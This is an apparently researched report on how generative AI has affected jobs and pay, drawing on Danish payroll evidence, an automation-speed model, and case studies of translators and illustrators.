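Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a fall in young people's employment in American payroll data, and early-career jobs also declined in several of the Danish occupations. If employers were replacing beginners with chatbots, the Danish decline should have been steeper in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, but it was not. The share of young workers in those workplaces changed by at most a third of a percentage point compared with other workplaces. Since 43% of workplaces encouraged use, this could account for at most 0.14 points of an overall fall of about 0.6 points.

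These findings are strong evidence against large early losses caused by adoption. However, firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, whether or not they had adopted it, and a comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss that. The later estimates also cannot rule out an effect of 1%. That would be the effect if firms had cut hours by a third of the 3% average time saving that Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported in an earlier version of the study.

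"Encouraged use" is also a measure of adoption, and gives little evidence of whether a firm redesigned its work. The results therefore fit a firm in the first year of the planning office example, which has the tool and is still learning to use it. The data also stop at the end of 2024, when workers mostly used chatbots to answer questions and draft text, and AI agents could not yet finish a day's work by themselves.

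### What has happened since

No later study links AI use to pay records as closely. *The uneven transition* (2026), an Ipsos survey of Danish employees in general, found that almost half had AI tools from their employer and one in five used AI daily, but half had no clear expectations about how to use it. Danish firms evidently still supply tools faster than they explain what the tools are for.

The small share of American firms that report an effect of AI on staffing has not grown. Tabarrok compares two rounds of a Census question in which 94.6% of firms reported no change in staffing in the winter of 2023–24 and 95.7% reported none two winters later, although measured AI use rose a good deal over that period.

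Firms also give AI much less work than it could do. Anthropic's economists have a measure called observed exposure, which counts the tasks a language model could speed up only if people actually use Claude for them at work, and gives more weight to tasks Claude does outright. It covers a fraction of the tasks that models could in principle help with. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

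Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. The employment cut would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. The forecast implies that demand will not grow enough to keep all current workers employed, which is the case of low demand elasticity. American employees who answered the same question expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives know their firms' plans, but they use AI for only an hour and a half a week and may not know the tools well.

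Researchers disagree about whether the American economy has passed the bottom of the productivity J-curve. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Brynjolfsson's view that the country is entering a "harvest phase". Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent rise in productivity growth mainly to factors that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

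Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, separates the effect of spending on AI from the effect of using it. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, since most of the equipment is imported. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the estimate to about 0.6%. Both estimates exclude productivity gains from AI. Furman thinks these gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

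In the same simulation, the boom lowers the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. In the national figures, jobs created by AI spending could therefore be hiding some of the jobs lost to AI use. If the spending falls, the loss of the jobs it created and the losses from AI use would show up together as higher unemployment, and would be hard to tell apart.

### When firms move faster than workers can

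For workers, it matters how many lose their jobs in the same few years. In Levy Yeyati's model, automation eventually takes over a fixed set of routine jobs, and only the speed varies. Displaced workers retrain, and each year some find non-routine work while others leave the labour force for good. More of them leave when the number entering retraining is large compared with the number it can place, and when competition from newcomers lowers wages in non-routine jobs.

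In his main example, applied to a town of 10,000 workers, 3,500 routine jobs eventually disappear. The logistic curve's growth rate, k, is 0.15 in the slow version, close to that of factory motors, and 1 in the fast version. Yearly displacement peaks at the midpoint of the curve, at 3,500 × k/4 workers. That is about 130 people a year in the slow town, some twenty years after automation begins, and 875 a year in the fast one, after three years. In both towns, about a fifth of the workers waiting each year find places through retraining.

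| | Slow (k = 0.15) | Fast (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost in the busiest year | about 130 | 875 |
| People who leave the labour force for good | 680 | 1,470 |
| Final wage in non-routine jobs, against the starting wage | 80% | 85% |

Both towns lose the same number of jobs, but about one in five displaced workers gives up looking for work in the slow town, compared with about two in five in the fast one. Wages end up higher in the fast town because fewer people are left to compete for jobs, so anyone who looked only at average pay would think it had coped better.

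Levy Yeyati calculates that the best speed for society in this example is a k of 0.36, and compares it with a market speed of 0.90. The 0.90 is only an illustration, and lies above the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that he takes from adoption surveys. Even that range is probably too high, because k in the model is the speed at which people lose their jobs, while the surveys measure how quickly firms adopt tools. The Danish results suggest that job loss can be close to zero even when adoption is fast.

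Most Danish chatbot users moved to other tasks in the same job, which the model also leaves out. Levy Yeyati points out that workers retrained by their own firms never join the queue, and in an extended version of the model the best speed is higher if new kinds of work appear quickly. But he assumes that retraining capacity stays fixed, and a recession could reduce it just as the queue grew.

In the logistic formula, t0 sets when the decline happens and k sets how steep it is, so a long lag does not guarantee a gentle decline. Firms could spend years learning to use AI without dismissing anyone, and then all reach the third year of the planning office example at about the same time. The delay would give governments time to add retraining places. In Levy Yeyati's model, places that exist before the peak help far more than places added during it, because people give up fastest when the queue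 is most congested. But governments would see little reason in the employment figures to pay for those places until the peak had begun.

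## Translation: a decline spread over more than a decade

Translators have competed with machines for longer than illustrators or call-centre staff. Free translation software reached the public in the 1990s and has improved in several steps since. Translators' losses were also gradual. Growth in their jobs slowed around 2010, agencies later cut translators' rates, and translators' share of American employment did not clearly fall until the 2020s.

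### What each generation of software could do

Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, recounts the early history of machine translation in an essay on AI and translators. Researchers tried it on an IBM 701 computer in 1954, and interest grew during the Cold War because the United States wanted to read Russian scientific papers. In 1966 the ALPAC report, an official American review, cast doubt on whether it would ever work, and funding fell. Babel Fish, which opened in 1997, was one of the first translation services open to anyone with an internet connection.

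Google Translate followed in 2006. It used statistics from huge collections of human translations to pick the most likely wording. The results were often clumsy, but readers could tell what a foreign web page or email was about. Google released a phone app in 2010, and by 2012 the service had more than 200 million users a month, according to *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018). Few of them would otherwise have paid a translator, but a business could now check for free whether a document was worth translating properly.

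Neural machine translation systems, which learn to translate whole sentences, arrived in 2016, and their output read much more fluently than that of earlier systems. Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, said in 2024 that Google Translate could have done about eight years earlier what OpenAI showed in its latest live translation demonstration. The neural systems made machine drafts good enough to be worth correcting. *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation* (2019) describes human correction of machine drafts as already standard practice in the industry, and gives manuals, patents and news as examples of texts that suit it.

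Large language models, which became widely available with ChatGPT in 2022, can also follow instructions about tone and terminology and revise their own drafts. *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* (Mao and Zheng, 2026) cites research that found the models comparable to people on non-literary texts. The models are weaker on literary language, cultural references, specialised terms and languages with little text to learn from. One manager Mao and Zheng interviewed, whose company adapts games for foreign markets, had set up a system in which AI drafts, reviews and revises translations by itself.

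Translation software therefore became capable in stages. It was good enough to give the gist of a text by about 2006, to draft factual texts in the major languages by about 2016, and to finish some routine texts without human help at some point after 2022.

### Jobs that employers never added

National figures cannot show whether free translation reduced translators' employment, because growing trade was raising demand for translators at the same time. Llanos-Paredes and Frey instead compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after the Google Translate app came out in 2010. They measured its use by how often people in each area searched for it on Google, and matched this with census survey data on translators' jobs and with data on wages and job advertisements. Their summary of the study, *Lost in translation* (VoxEU, 2025), reports that translator employment declined in areas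 that adopted Google Translate more.

Simply comparing areas could mislead, because a local slump might lead firms both to hire fewer translators and to use free software to save money. Google Translate would then appear to have caused job losses that were due to the slump. Economists address this with an instrumental variable, something that makes people in some areas use the tool more but has no other connection with translators' jobs. They then compare areas using only the differences in use that this variable explains. If jobs still do worse where the variable predicts higher use, a local slump is unlikely to be the reason.

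Llanos-Paredes and Frey got the same negative result with this method. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat an analysis where no effect should appear, to check that the method itself was not producing one. An instrumental variable gives a reliable estimate only if it is connected with the outcome solely through the variable being studied, an assumption that data can support but not prove.

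Two secondary summaries, Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), which is a set of machine-written lecture notes, and Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), put the effect at about 0.7 percentage points less growth in translators' jobs for each 1% rise in use of Google Translate. Suppose two cities each have 200 translators, and the number in one grows by 10%, to 220. If use of Google Translate rose by 5 percentage points more in the other city, the number there would grow by only 6.5%, to 213.

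Nobody in the second city has been dismissed, but seven people who would have become translators are doing something else. Frey estimates that about 28,000 translator jobs were missing in this way across the United States between 2010 and 2023, or a little over 2,000 a year. This kind of displacement is very hard to notice because companies don't announce jobs they didn't create, and a graduate who can't find a translation job in a growing profession has no reason to blame a phone app.

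The effect on pay is less clear. According to Mindplex, wages dipped after Google Translate appeared, then recovered as translators moved to texts too hard for the software. But average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise, if the worst-paid translators leave. Pay can also recover in dollars and still fall behind other workers' pay.

The founder of wxrks, a translation technology company, objected in Gomes's *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?* that searches for Google Translate are weak evidence about the job market. Searches are a crude measure, because they include tourists looking up menus but miss law firms with their own translation software. However, the comparison only requires that areas with more searches also tend to use machine translation more. Random errors in such a measure usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

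The study also found losses outside the profession. Employers' demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German in job advertisements grew more slowly where people used machine translation more, though the effect was milder in IT and engineering. Counts of translators don't include workers such as a bilingual receptionist who no longer earns extra for her second language.

### Half the rate for correcting a draft

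Most freelance translators work for agencies. A television company that wanted Czech subtitles for an English series, for example, used to pay an agency, which paid a freelancer a fixed rate per minute of video to write them. Under post-editing, the agency first runs the script through translation software, then pays the freelancer a lower rate to correct the machine's Czech against the English. The client may get some of the saving as a discount.

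*How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 Financial Times newsletter, describes cuts in translators' pay. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television shows in Czech, said a large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in her field had cut rates per word by about half. The Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2023) put post-editing rates at around half the rates for original translation.

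In China, according to Huxiu's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026), the usual price of written translation has fallen from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200 or less. The earlier price was for high-end work, so the fall for ordinary texts was probably smaller. Agencies have repeatedly cut rates by 5 to 15 yuan at a time since 2024, and some no longer pay for passages that repeat.

Whether a translator loses income from this depends on how much faster she can work. At half the rate she has to work twice as fast to earn the same per hour, and at Čermoch's new rate more than three times as fast. To measure the difference in speed, Silvia Terribile, a researcher at the University of Manchester, analysed 90 million words that 879 linguists had translated for one company over two and a half years, in 11 language pairs (*Is post-editing really faster than human translation?*, 2023).

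Terribile reports that post-editors worked 66% faster on average than people translating from scratch, but the gain varied widely between languages. From English into French they were 130% faster, and from English into Swedish they were 7% slower. From English into Polish the average gain was 18%, but a few very quick jobs had pulled it up, and in 89% of the tasks post-editing was on average 4% slower.

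The table applies these speeds to a hypothetical translator who translates 500 words an hour and earns 10 cents a word for translation and 5 cents a word for post-editing.

| | Words per hour | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Translating from scratch | 500 | $50.00 |
| Post-editing, average of all languages | 830 | $41.50 |
| Post-editing, English to French | 1,150 | $57.50 |
| Post-editing, English to Polish, 89% of tasks | 480 | $24.00 |
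| Post-editing, English to Swedish | 465 | $23.25 |

If her speed improves by the average amount, she earns 17% less for the same hours. Her income for a 30-hour week falls from $1,500 to $1,245, but an employment survey would still record her as a translator working 30 hours. She would earn more than before if she translated into French, but would lose more than half her income if she translated into Polish or Swedish.

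Terribile's data come from ordinary commercial work, so the company may have chosen easier texts for post-editing, which would exaggerate the gain. Slator's *Machine Translation Quality and Post Editing Speed Research* describes an experiment in which people translating news, leases and technical documents from scratch were not significantly slower than post-editors. Both studies tested neural translation rather than language models. Among the translators Mao and Zheng interviewed who had post-edited before, about half found AI drafts easier to revise than older machine translations, so the gain has probably grown.

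Post-editing can be slow because the translator has to read two texts instead of one. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, told the Financial Times that checking a draft thoroughly is "two or three times harder than pure translation work". Errors are also hard to spot in fluent machine output, since a wrong sentence can read as smoothly as a right one. Because the errors could be anywhere, the translator has to check the whole draft.

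Some agencies try to pay for effort by counting how many characters the translator changed, so a translator who spends an hour confirming that a contract contains no mistakes would earn almost nothing. Terribile found that this count was only weakly related to the time the work took, and warned that it could encourage unnecessary changes.

*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) blames the way companies use the software more than the software itself, because agencies impose post-editing at poor rates and without negotiation. Translators have little power to refuse this work when others will accept it. The Financial Times reports that many experienced translators turn post-editing down and are replaced by less skilled people. In Gans's model, pay depends on the most expert task left in a job. For translators, that task was working out how to express a meaning in another language,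 and the machine now makes the first attempt at it.

### Faster losses on freelance platforms

Losses show up quickly on platforms such as Upwork, because clients buy one job at a time and the platform records each sale. Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal studied one such market in *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*. Google switched language pairs to neural translation at different times in 2016 and 2017, so the researchers could compare pairs that had already switched with pairs that had not. Sales of human translation fell, most of all for analytical texts.

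*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) estimates that sales of these texts fell by 13% to 20%. Translators' earnings on the platform fell too, but their prices barely changed, so prices alone would not have shown the effect of neural translation in 2017. At the agencies, people kept their work but at lower rates.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had a larger effect. *AI and Jobs* (2023) compared freelance translators with similar freelancers in construction design, whose work ChatGPT could hardly do, in a matched sample of 2,276 people. The translators took on fewer translation jobs, and their earnings from translation fell by 29.7% relative to the designers' earnings. Some translators may have made up part of the loss with other work.

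Translation projects advertised on the main freelance platforms fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to Oxford researchers' Online Labour Index, as reported by the Financial Times. This figure has no comparison group, so it includes any general decline in freelance work. Clients may also have moved projects off the platforms.

With ChatGPT, the delay between a better tool and lost commissions was less than a year. Freelancers on platforms often do small, separate jobs for clients they have never met, and a client who decides to use software doesn't post the next job.

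### Why translators seemed to be thriving in 2024

Employment figures were much more positive. Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs*, a June 2024 article from NPR's Planet Money, reported that the number of interpreters and translators in the United States grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018. Another official series showed 11% growth between 2020 and 2023. The typical interpreter or translator earned about $57,000 a year, against about $48,000 for all workers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of jobs to grow another 4% over ten years.

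Many people at the time thought AI was not replacing translators. Lightcast, which sells job-market data, said in *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) that translation apps had not reduced the number of job advertisements for language professionals. The report drew on *Not lost in translation*, an OECD paper about vacancies in ten countries between 2015 and 2019, before language models were in general use. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Planet Money that AI was still too unreliable to replace translators, though he expected most of them to earn less as AI made translation cheaper.

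This was a reasonable reading of the figures available in 2024, but those figures were poorly suited to detecting displacement. They showed whether the number of jobs was rising, whereas Llanos-Paredes and Frey asked how much faster it would have risen without machine translation. The recent series began in 2020, a pandemic year with unusually low employment, and ended only a year after ChatGPT's release. It also combined translators with interpreters, who work with speech and whose jobs were safer.

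The Financial Times' 2026 analysis is much gloomier. Translators' and interpreters' share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their numbers have fallen markedly in the last five years. For the first time, their typical pay is consistently below the economy-wide average. The fall seems to have begun around 2021, so ChatGPT can't explain all of it.

The same analysis shows that growth in the number of translators became very slow around 2010, which is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's figure of 49.4% growth in the decade to 2018. The newspaper's data cover employees but not freelancers, and differences in how the sources count people may explain part of the disagreement. Llanos-Paredes and Frey's result depends less on which national series is right, because they compared places.

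Measured from Google Translate's launch in 2006, the lag was about four years until job growth slowed and about fifteen until employment fell.

### Surveys of the profession

Translators reported losses well before these showed up in employment figures. The Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, surveyed its members and other authors in January 2024, five months before the Planet Money article. European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 36% of the translators had already lost work to generative AI. Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation* adds that 43% said AI had reduced their income and 77% expected it to do so. People who have lost work are more likely to answer such a survey, so the true shares may be lower.

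*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) surveyed members of the province's professional association in late 2025. Many reported losing work and seeing the rest shift towards post-editing. Of the 197 people who answered the question, 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI, and another 17.8% were undecided. Only 175 of about 2,750 members finished the questionnaire, and people who had already left the profession could not answer.

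Mao and Zheng interviewed 41 translators, nearly all of them Chinese, in the spring of 2025. Just over half described lower rates, tighter deadlines and less work, and thought AI's effects were worse than those of earlier machine translation. One large internet company had closed its translation department. A state-owned company had kept its translators but moved them to secretarial work. One client asked a translator whether he used AI, then paid him less because he did. Mao and Zheng recruited the interviewees through LinkedIn, and most used AI often, so they may not represent the profession.

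The losses fall hardest on beginners. According to Huxiu, new translators in China used to gain experience on easy, low-paid texts, but AI now does many of these, and clients choose translators with years of completed projects. As a result, few beginners can get the experience they need to be hired. Experienced translators may also be less willing to teach them. Of the 48 people in the Quebec survey who were in a position to supervise students, 27.1% were no longer willing to and 20.8% were less willing than before.

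Training is also shrinking. The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, one of the best-known American schools for translators, announced in 2025 that it would end its on-campus graduate programmes in summer 2027. Many people in the trade blame AI, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (2026). Employment in an occupation that takes on few beginners can hold up for years, then fall quickly as older workers retire.

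### Work that held up

A mistranslated dose or contract clause can cost far more than the translation, so clients in medicine and law still want a person to check the text and answer for it. Some of this work also stays with people because it is confidential. Confidentiality was the main reason translators in Mao and Zheng's study gave for avoiding AI, and two agency translators began using it only after their employers installed their own secure servers. Agencies can remove that obstacle by buying secure servers, but the servers don't reduce the cost of a serious error.

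American civil rights law requires institutions such as courts and schools to provide language services, which sustains demand for them. But that duty does not by itself require a human to do the work.

Interpreters have lost less work than translators because they work live, often in sensitive meetings where nobody can go back and correct a mistake. The founder of a Chinese translation company told Huxiu that she now charges direct clients up to 8,000 yuan a day for high-end medical interpreting, compared with 3,500 yuan in 2017. Her company's income is back to about 600,000 to 700,000 yuan a year after halving in the pandemic. But cheap AI subtitles have replaced interpreters at small and medium-sized events, and interpreting orders in China overall have fallen by at least 20%.

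Jobs that survive may also get worse. Interpreters at the American company LanguageLine have kept their jobs, but they describe heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026).

Literary translation is less secure than its reputation suggests. Peng Tianyang, who heads a translation school in Beijing, said in June 2026 that no reputable publisher prints raw machine output. Yet Publishers Weekly, citing PEN America's *Fairness in Publishing*, reports that the French division of the romance publisher Harlequin stopped using many of its translators in January 2026. The PEN America report is based on interviews with 17 translators and 20 editors. Romance publishers release many books written to a familiar pattern, and their buyers may accept a plainer translation than readers of literary fiction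 would.

### Does cheaper translation create more work for people?

Von Ahn argued in 2024 that combining people and software had made translation so much cheaper that demand had grown strongly. Whether that keeps translators in work depends on how much more translation their clients buy.

Suppose an agency charges 40% less for post-editing than for translation from scratch. A client who spends the whole saving on extra translation can buy 67% more words for the same money. At Terribile's average speeds, the larger order takes almost the same number of hours as the original, so nobody loses work. This corresponds to a demand elasticity of one in the earlier employment formula. But if translators receive half the old rate per word, their total income still falls by 17%. If the client orders only 30% more words, hours fall by 22% and income by 35%.

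Spending on translation does not seem to have grown fast enough to prevent losses. Frey puts the American industry's revenue at $33.5 billion in 2012 and $37 billion in 2021, a rise of 10%. Consumer prices rose by about 18% in the same period, so real spending fell unless his figures already allow for inflation. The price per word was also falling, so clients probably bought more words, but some of the revenue went to companies selling software.

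The best evidence that cheaper translation raises demand comes from eBay, which introduced its own machine translation for listings and searches. *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade*, NBER's summary of a paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu, reports that exports through the site rose by 17.5%. Sellers gained a great deal from the translation, but software did all of it, and they would never have paid a person to do it.

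The Financial Times reports that more companies are dropping post-editors, who check and correct machine translations, because they are satisfied with the machine's version. A Chinese industry report cited by Peng found that nearly 30% of translation tasks now involve no human translator, and about 40% are machine drafts that people correct. The industry's output fell in 2025, but that figure excludes technology companies that sell AI translation, which may have taken much of the new demand.

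## Illustration: early losses in a market of one-off commissions

Illustrators and designers began to lose commissions within months of the first usable image generators reaching the public in 2022, while translators' losses built up over more than a decade. Much of the difference comes from pictures being bought mostly as one-off commissions.

### Why buyers could switch so quickly

A magazine editor hires an illustrator for a single drawing, and the arrangement ends when the illustrator delivers it. If the editor uses an image generator for the next article, she doesn't have to dismiss anyone or end a contract, and the illustrator doesn't hear from her.

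Suppose buyers need 1,000 pictures a month, and a new image generator is good enough for a fifth of them. If the buyers commission each picture separately, orders to illustrators can fall to 800 the next month. If salaried illustrators make the pictures, and their employers cut jobs only by not replacing the 12% of staff who leave each year, cutting staff by a fifth takes about 21 months.

Trying a generator also costs very little. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) estimates that an Indian designer charges roughly ₹150 to ₹3,000 for a single piece, while a Midjourney picture costs ₹3 to ₹4. A buyer who makes twenty pictures to get one she likes spends at most ₹80, plus her own time. Generators can also save a lot of time. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, a graphic designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and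 now takes at most 15 minutes with AI.

The buyer can also judge the result herself. Anyone can see whether a picture suits a blog post, whereas a company that can't read Czech has to pay someone to find the errors in a Czech translation. If a background figure has six fingers, the buyer can generate another picture or decide that her readers won't notice. That kind of mistake is usually acceptable on a birthday invitation, though not in a surgical textbook.

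### When usable generators arrived

Midjourney opened to the public in July 2022, Stable Diffusion in August and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 in September. OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2 in April, but people had to join a waiting list to use it. July 2022 is therefore a reasonable arrival date for AI's ability to make simple stand-alone pictures.

The turning point came later for other kinds of illustration. For Japanese-style anime art, it came on 3 October 2022, when the American company Anlatan added an image generator to its writing service, NovelAI, for as little as $10 a month. It came later still for comics, because the generators of 2022 could not draw the same character consistently from one panel to the next.

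### Fewer postings on a freelance platform

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) collected about 1.39 million job postings from a large international freelance platform, covering July 2021 to July 2023. They grouped the postings by the skills employers asked for, then used difference-in-differences to compare work that AI could affect with "manual-intensive" work (data entry, video services and audio services).

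After ChatGPT's release, postings for writing, coding and engineering fell by 21% relative to manual jobs, and postings for writing alone fell by 30%. For pictures, Demirci and colleagues measured from 20 July 2022 and found that postings for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by about 17% relative to manual jobs within a year.

Some summaries of the study give 13% instead. The 2024 paper contains both figures, because it measures the fall over two periods:

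| Change in postings relative to manual jobs | July 2022 to July 2023 | July 2022 to ChatGPT's release in November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic design | −18% | −15% |
| 3D modelling | −16% | −10% |
| Both | −17% | −13% |

Xinrong Zhu gave the 13% figure in an article for Imperial College London. She described a sample of 1.73 million postings, so she was probably working from a different draft. Still, 13% matches the result for the shorter period. The version that Demirci and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2025 gives 17%.

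The shorter period better isolates the effect of image generators, because ChatGPT could not yet have affected the results. Demirci and colleagues attribute the larger fall over the longer period to buyers having more time to learn about the tools. The lag was short by either measure, since a difference had appeared within about four months.

The "graphic design" group is much broader than illustration. Its most common skills include logo design, website design and the programming language PHP, and illustration ranks tenth. A missing posting also doesn't always mean a lost commission, because as few as a quarter of postings in these data led to a hire.

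### Were postings already falling?

Plagiarism Today's *Does AI Replace Human Creators?* objects that postings for image work had peaked about six months before AI image generators came out. If postings were already falling, AI may have had little to do with the later decline.

Postings were falling across the platform. Based on the averages in the 2024 paper, weekly postings per country fell by roughly 29% in image work after July 2022 and by about 14% in manual jobs. The 17% figure excludes this shared decline. Image work kept 71% of its postings and manual work kept 86%, and 0.71 divided by 0.86 is 0.83, a relative decline of 17%.

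Image work is unlikely to have already been falling faster than manual work before the generators arrived. Demirci and colleagues checked the monthly gaps between the two groups before July 2022 and found no significant difference (p = 0.73). When they reran the analysis with a false starting date of January 2022, the estimated effect was only about half a per cent. However, the image comparison uses only five groups of jobs, which is few for a reliable statistical test.

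The size of the effect is less certain. Demirci and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other statistical methods, and the estimated fall for graphic design ranged from 12% to 17%. For 3D modelling, one method gave an estimate of only 3%, which could easily be chance.

The main estimate also gives each of 61 countries equal weight, however few jobs its employers post. Across all countries combined, graphic design and 3D modelling made up 27.6% of the platform's postings before the generators came out and 30.2% afterwards, because writing and coding postings fell more. The manual jobs' share grew from 12.2% to 13.5%. The number of image jobs per manual job therefore fell only 1%, from about 2.27 to 2.24. The 17% fall describes a typical country, and the platform as a whole may have lost far less image work.

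Results from Upwork are closer to the smaller figure. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* summarises research by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, who compared freelancers in more and less exposed kinds of work. After image generators came out, the more exposed freelancers won about 2% fewer contracts a month and earned about 5% less. The losses were still growing when the data ended, six to eight months after the launches. Unlike Demirci and colleagues, Hui and colleagues measured completed hires and earnings, which better reflect what freelancers lost.

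### Pictures on Pixiv

Pixiv, a Japanese website, is the largest platform for sharing anime- and manga-style art. Artists post work there for free and use the attention to sell subscriptions, books and commissions. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) examines about 10.5 million posts uploaded to the site between April 2021 and March 2023.

The study uses NovelAI's October 2022 launch as the event because NovelAI mattered far more to these artists than other generators did. By July 2025, Pixiv had about 360,000 posts labelled with NovelAI's name, compared with fewer than 12,000 each for Midjourney and DALL-E. In November 2022, about 22% of new illustrations on the site were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were.

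Comics served as the comparison group because a comic needs a character to have the same hair, clothes and belongings in every panel, and NovelAI could draw these differently each time, even from the same instructions. Kim and colleagues asked it twice for a character in a business suit playing the guitar, and the two pictures showed different shirts and different guitars. Either would do as a single illustration, but a reader would notice the change between two panels of a comic.

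Fewer than 0.5% of the artists already on the site switched to posting mainly AI pictures, so the study mostly shows what happened to people who kept drawing. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists', which for the average illustrator means about two fewer pictures a year. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch. Some illustrators cut back much more than others:

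| Illustrators | Change in uploads relative to comic artists |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Those who mostly linked their posts to sales sites | −14.3% |
| Everyone else | −9.4% |
| The 1% who had posted most often | about −15% |
| The half who had posted least often | about +7% |

AI may have increased occasional artists' work by helping them with sketches or details, but the researchers call this speculative. The losses among frequent artists suggest that studies of well-known artists can overstate the average effect. Lin's *Hiding From Generative AI* found a larger fall, of 21%, among digital artists on DeviantArt after the website introduced its own generator in November 2022. DeviantArt also used members' work to train AI by default, so some artists may have stopped posting to protect their pictures.

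Kim and colleagues looked for signs that competition was also driving the fall on Pixiv. New bookmarks, which users add to save pictures, fell by 28.5% to 32.4% per human illustration relative to those per comic. The newcomers who used AI posted about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for the established illustrators. In the first three months after upload, AI illustrations gained an average of 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for human ones.

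The researchers then compared artists who draw characters from different franchises, such as Pokémon or the video game Genshin Impact. Suppose one franchise gained one AI picture a month for every ten illustrations posted before the launch, and another gained five. By their estimates, bookmarks would fall by a further 38% in the second franchise, and uploads by a further 6%. The evidence for the drop in bookmarks is strong, but the drop in uploads could be due to chance (p = 0.075).

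Artists in the most affected areas changed what they drew. They used fewer of the labels that were common on AI pictures, and they spread their work over more franchises.

The bookmark figure probably exaggerates the loss a little, since a viewer who moves from illustrations to comics lowers the bookmark count for one group and raises it for the other. The study also covers only six months after the launch, and Kim and colleagues could not see what artists earned. An artist with fewer admirers has fewer people to sell to, so the declines in uploads and bookmarks are early signs of displacement, though they are not displacement in themselves.

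### What artists report about their income

Researchers can ask about income directly in surveys, but only some people choose to respond. For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional artists between October 2025 and January 2026. They checked portfolios or similar evidence for most respondents. Of the 372 who answered a question about their livelihood, three-quarters lived mainly off their art.

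Of the respondents, 54% said AI had reduced their income and 43% reported no effect on it. Sixty-one percent reported disruption to their jobs or businesses, and 90% said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn. A third had to deliver work faster than before.

Jiang and colleagues recruited artists through social media, a convention and personal contacts, and warn that people with strong negative views may have been more likely to take part. In their sample, 99% disliked generative AI and 85% never used it at work. Among the Bangladeshi freelancers, 10 of the 11 who worked in design and media used AI tools, and 7 of them said AI was replacing work. The two groups may really differ this much, but how the researchers found them probably affected the results too.

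Surveys by professional bodies have the same problem. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a 2026 report by five British organisations, including the Association of Illustrators. The report drew on more than 10,000 creators and called for new protections. The Independent reports that nearly a third of the illustrators had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of AI.

Publishers Weekly gives other figures from the same report, in which 37% of the Society of Authors' illustrators had lower earnings because of AI and 26% had lost commissions. These figures are probably older than the report, because the ones Publishers Weekly gives for literary translators, 43% and 36%, match those in the Society's January 2024 survey.

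Low response rates leave a lot of room for error. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), about 600 of the Association of Photographers' 3,000 members answered its survey, and 58% of them, or about 350 people, had lost work to AI. The share among all members could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 2,400 had lost work, to 92%, if all of them had. The respondents' income had also risen by 10% in a year, so a photographer who loses work to AI may still earn more overall.

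The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* describes a spring 2026 survey of about 300 illustrators, designers and other visual creators in Japan, run by the newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association. In the survey, 22% said AI had lowered their income over the past year, mainly because companies placed fewer orders.

None of these surveys followed the same artists from before 2022, so none can show what artists would have earned without AI. They also miss people who gave up illustration. The Daily Cartoonist (2025) reports that median earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but falling for part-timers. If full-time illustrators who lose clients become part-timers, the full-time median can rise even if nobody earns more.

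### Work that lasted

Darren Di Lieto, who wrote the survey report that The Daily Cartoonist covered, said that children's publishing still looked strong and that many artists continued to get private commissions and editorial work. Illustrators also sell prints online and at conventions.

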